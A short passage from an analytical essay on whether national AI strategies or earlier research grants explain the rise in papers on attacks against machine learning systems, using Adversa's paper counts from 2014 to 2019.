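National strategies are harder to rule out as a cause. Adversa suggests that they led to more research, and the American plan of October 2016 came just before the jump from 56 papers to 218. But output had already grown from 5 papers in 2014 to 56 in 2016, and a plan leads to papers only after budgets, calls for proposals and hiring. The American plan therefore came too late to have started the rise, though it could have contributed to the growth of 2018 and 2019.

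Ordinary research grants could have mattered from the beginning. The Army Research Laboratory was already funding attack research in 2015, and a timeline of major programmes leaves out grants to university groups. One person could read the acknowledgements of Adversa's 95 papers from 2010 to 2016 in a few days and find out how many of the field's early researchers had government support.
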